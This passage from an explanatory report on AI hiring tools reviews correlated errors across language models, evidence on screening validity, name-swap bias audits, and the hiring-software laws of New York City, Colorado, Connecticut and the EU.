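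*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) covered more than 350 models and is more directly relevant to hiring because it included a resume-screening task. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

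So as more hiring software relies on the best language models, the table's row for ten independent systems applies to fewer markets. The models in the study are now old, and the result doesn't show how often two of today's systems would wrongly reject the same person. But it suggests that as models become more accurate, they may also become more alike.

### Whether the screens pick better workers

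Some human judgment of job applicants is poor, which gives employers a good reason to want automated screening. In a 2022 review of selection research, Sackett and colleagues estimated how strongly different methods correlate with later job performance, where 0 means useless and 1 means perfect. No method came close to 1. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and is marked by the same scheme, scored 0.42, while unstructured interviews scored 0.19. If performance and ratings both follow a bell curve, a person rated in the top half in structured interviews has about a 64% chance of doing the job better than average, compared with 56% for unstructured interviews.

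Software can apply the same structured method to every applicant. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days. Among those given a choice, 78% preferred the AI. This is strong evidence for one type of job, although staying a month is only a rough measure of performance.

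Letting recruiters overrule an automated score may protect an individual applicant from being shut out everywhere, but it may also lead to worse hires on average. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. New hires stayed about 15% longer with the test, and managers who overruled it more often hired workers who left sooner.

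These results concern tools that researchers could test, and vendors of resume screening software have published much less about theirs. Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy examined 18 vendors of hiring assessments in 2020 and found that few disclosed much about how they had validated their products. A model trained to predict whom employers hired, as Eightfold's partly is, may learn employers' preferences rather than who does the job well.

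### Audits for bias

Researchers audit screening models by changing only the name on a resume. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did this in 2024 with three language models and more than 500 resumes. The models favored names associated with White people in 85% of the comparisons and women's names in 11%. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) tested five other models on about 361,000 invented resumes and found that they gave women higher scores than equally qualified men and gave Black men lower scores. Both audits found bias against Black men, but their results for women differed, which suggests that the direction of bias depends on the model and the method. An employer can't assume that a result for one product applies to another.

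Human recruiters aren't neutral either. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies, and those with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to get a reply. A biased model could therefore still be an improvement on human recruiters. The danger is that the same model may screen applicants for hundreds of companies, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only one company's applicants.

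Having a person check the model's work may not correct the bias. In another University of Washington experiment in 2025, 528 people chose between applicants with and without help from a simulated AI. They picked White and non-White applicants equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favored one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

Applicants have found a way to influence the scores. In a 2025 study, Xu, Li and Jiang reported that language models usually rate resumes they wrote higher than resumes written by people. An applicant who guesses which model an employer uses, and writes a resume with it, can therefore gain an advantage unrelated to the job. This form of evasion works only until everyone does it, and it penalizes people who write their own resumes.

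### New York City's audit law

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing the first American law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. An employer may not use such a tool to make or substantially assist a hiring decision unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool ten business days before using it.

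The audit calculates impact ratios. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply. Auditors must report on sex, race and ethnicity but not on age or disability, so an audit would not test the age discrimination claim that 15,000 people have joined against Workday. The notice must tell applicants how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

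Few employers appear to comply. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and some may have decided that a recruiter's involvement exempted them. The law's main weakness is that it leaves that judgment to the employer.

Enforcement has been weak. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the penalty as up to $1,500 per violation per day. But a December 2025 audit by New York State's comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department had received two complaints in two years, and applicants who don't know that software scored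 them wouldn't know to complain.

### Colorado, Connecticut and the European Union

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions, assess their systems regularly, and let rejected people appeal to a human where feasible. After objections from business, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version, due to start on January 1, 2027, drops the general duty of care and the assessments. It still requires companies to tell people that software is involved, explain refusals, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review.

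The surviving parts may be more useful to an individual, since they provide the notice and the reason that Mobley and Kistler lacked. The lost duties would have required companies to look for patterns that no single applicant can see. Connecticut has addressed liability instead. Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defense against a discrimination claim.

Private lawsuits matter more now that federal agencies have pulled back from disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies to give these cases the lowest priority, but the law still allows applicants to sue. California's rules, in force since October 2025, make such suits easier to prove by requiring employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years.

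The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Makers of this software will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and employers will have to tell candidates they are using it. People significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask what part the system played. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards companies need were late.

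Until then, European applicants have two narrower protections. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned software that infers emotions in the workplace, and the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment, so an employer couldn't use it to judge whether a candidate looked enthusiastic on video. Data protection law also limits decisions made solely by software. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a vendor's score may itself count as such a decision if the employer draws strongly on it, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.
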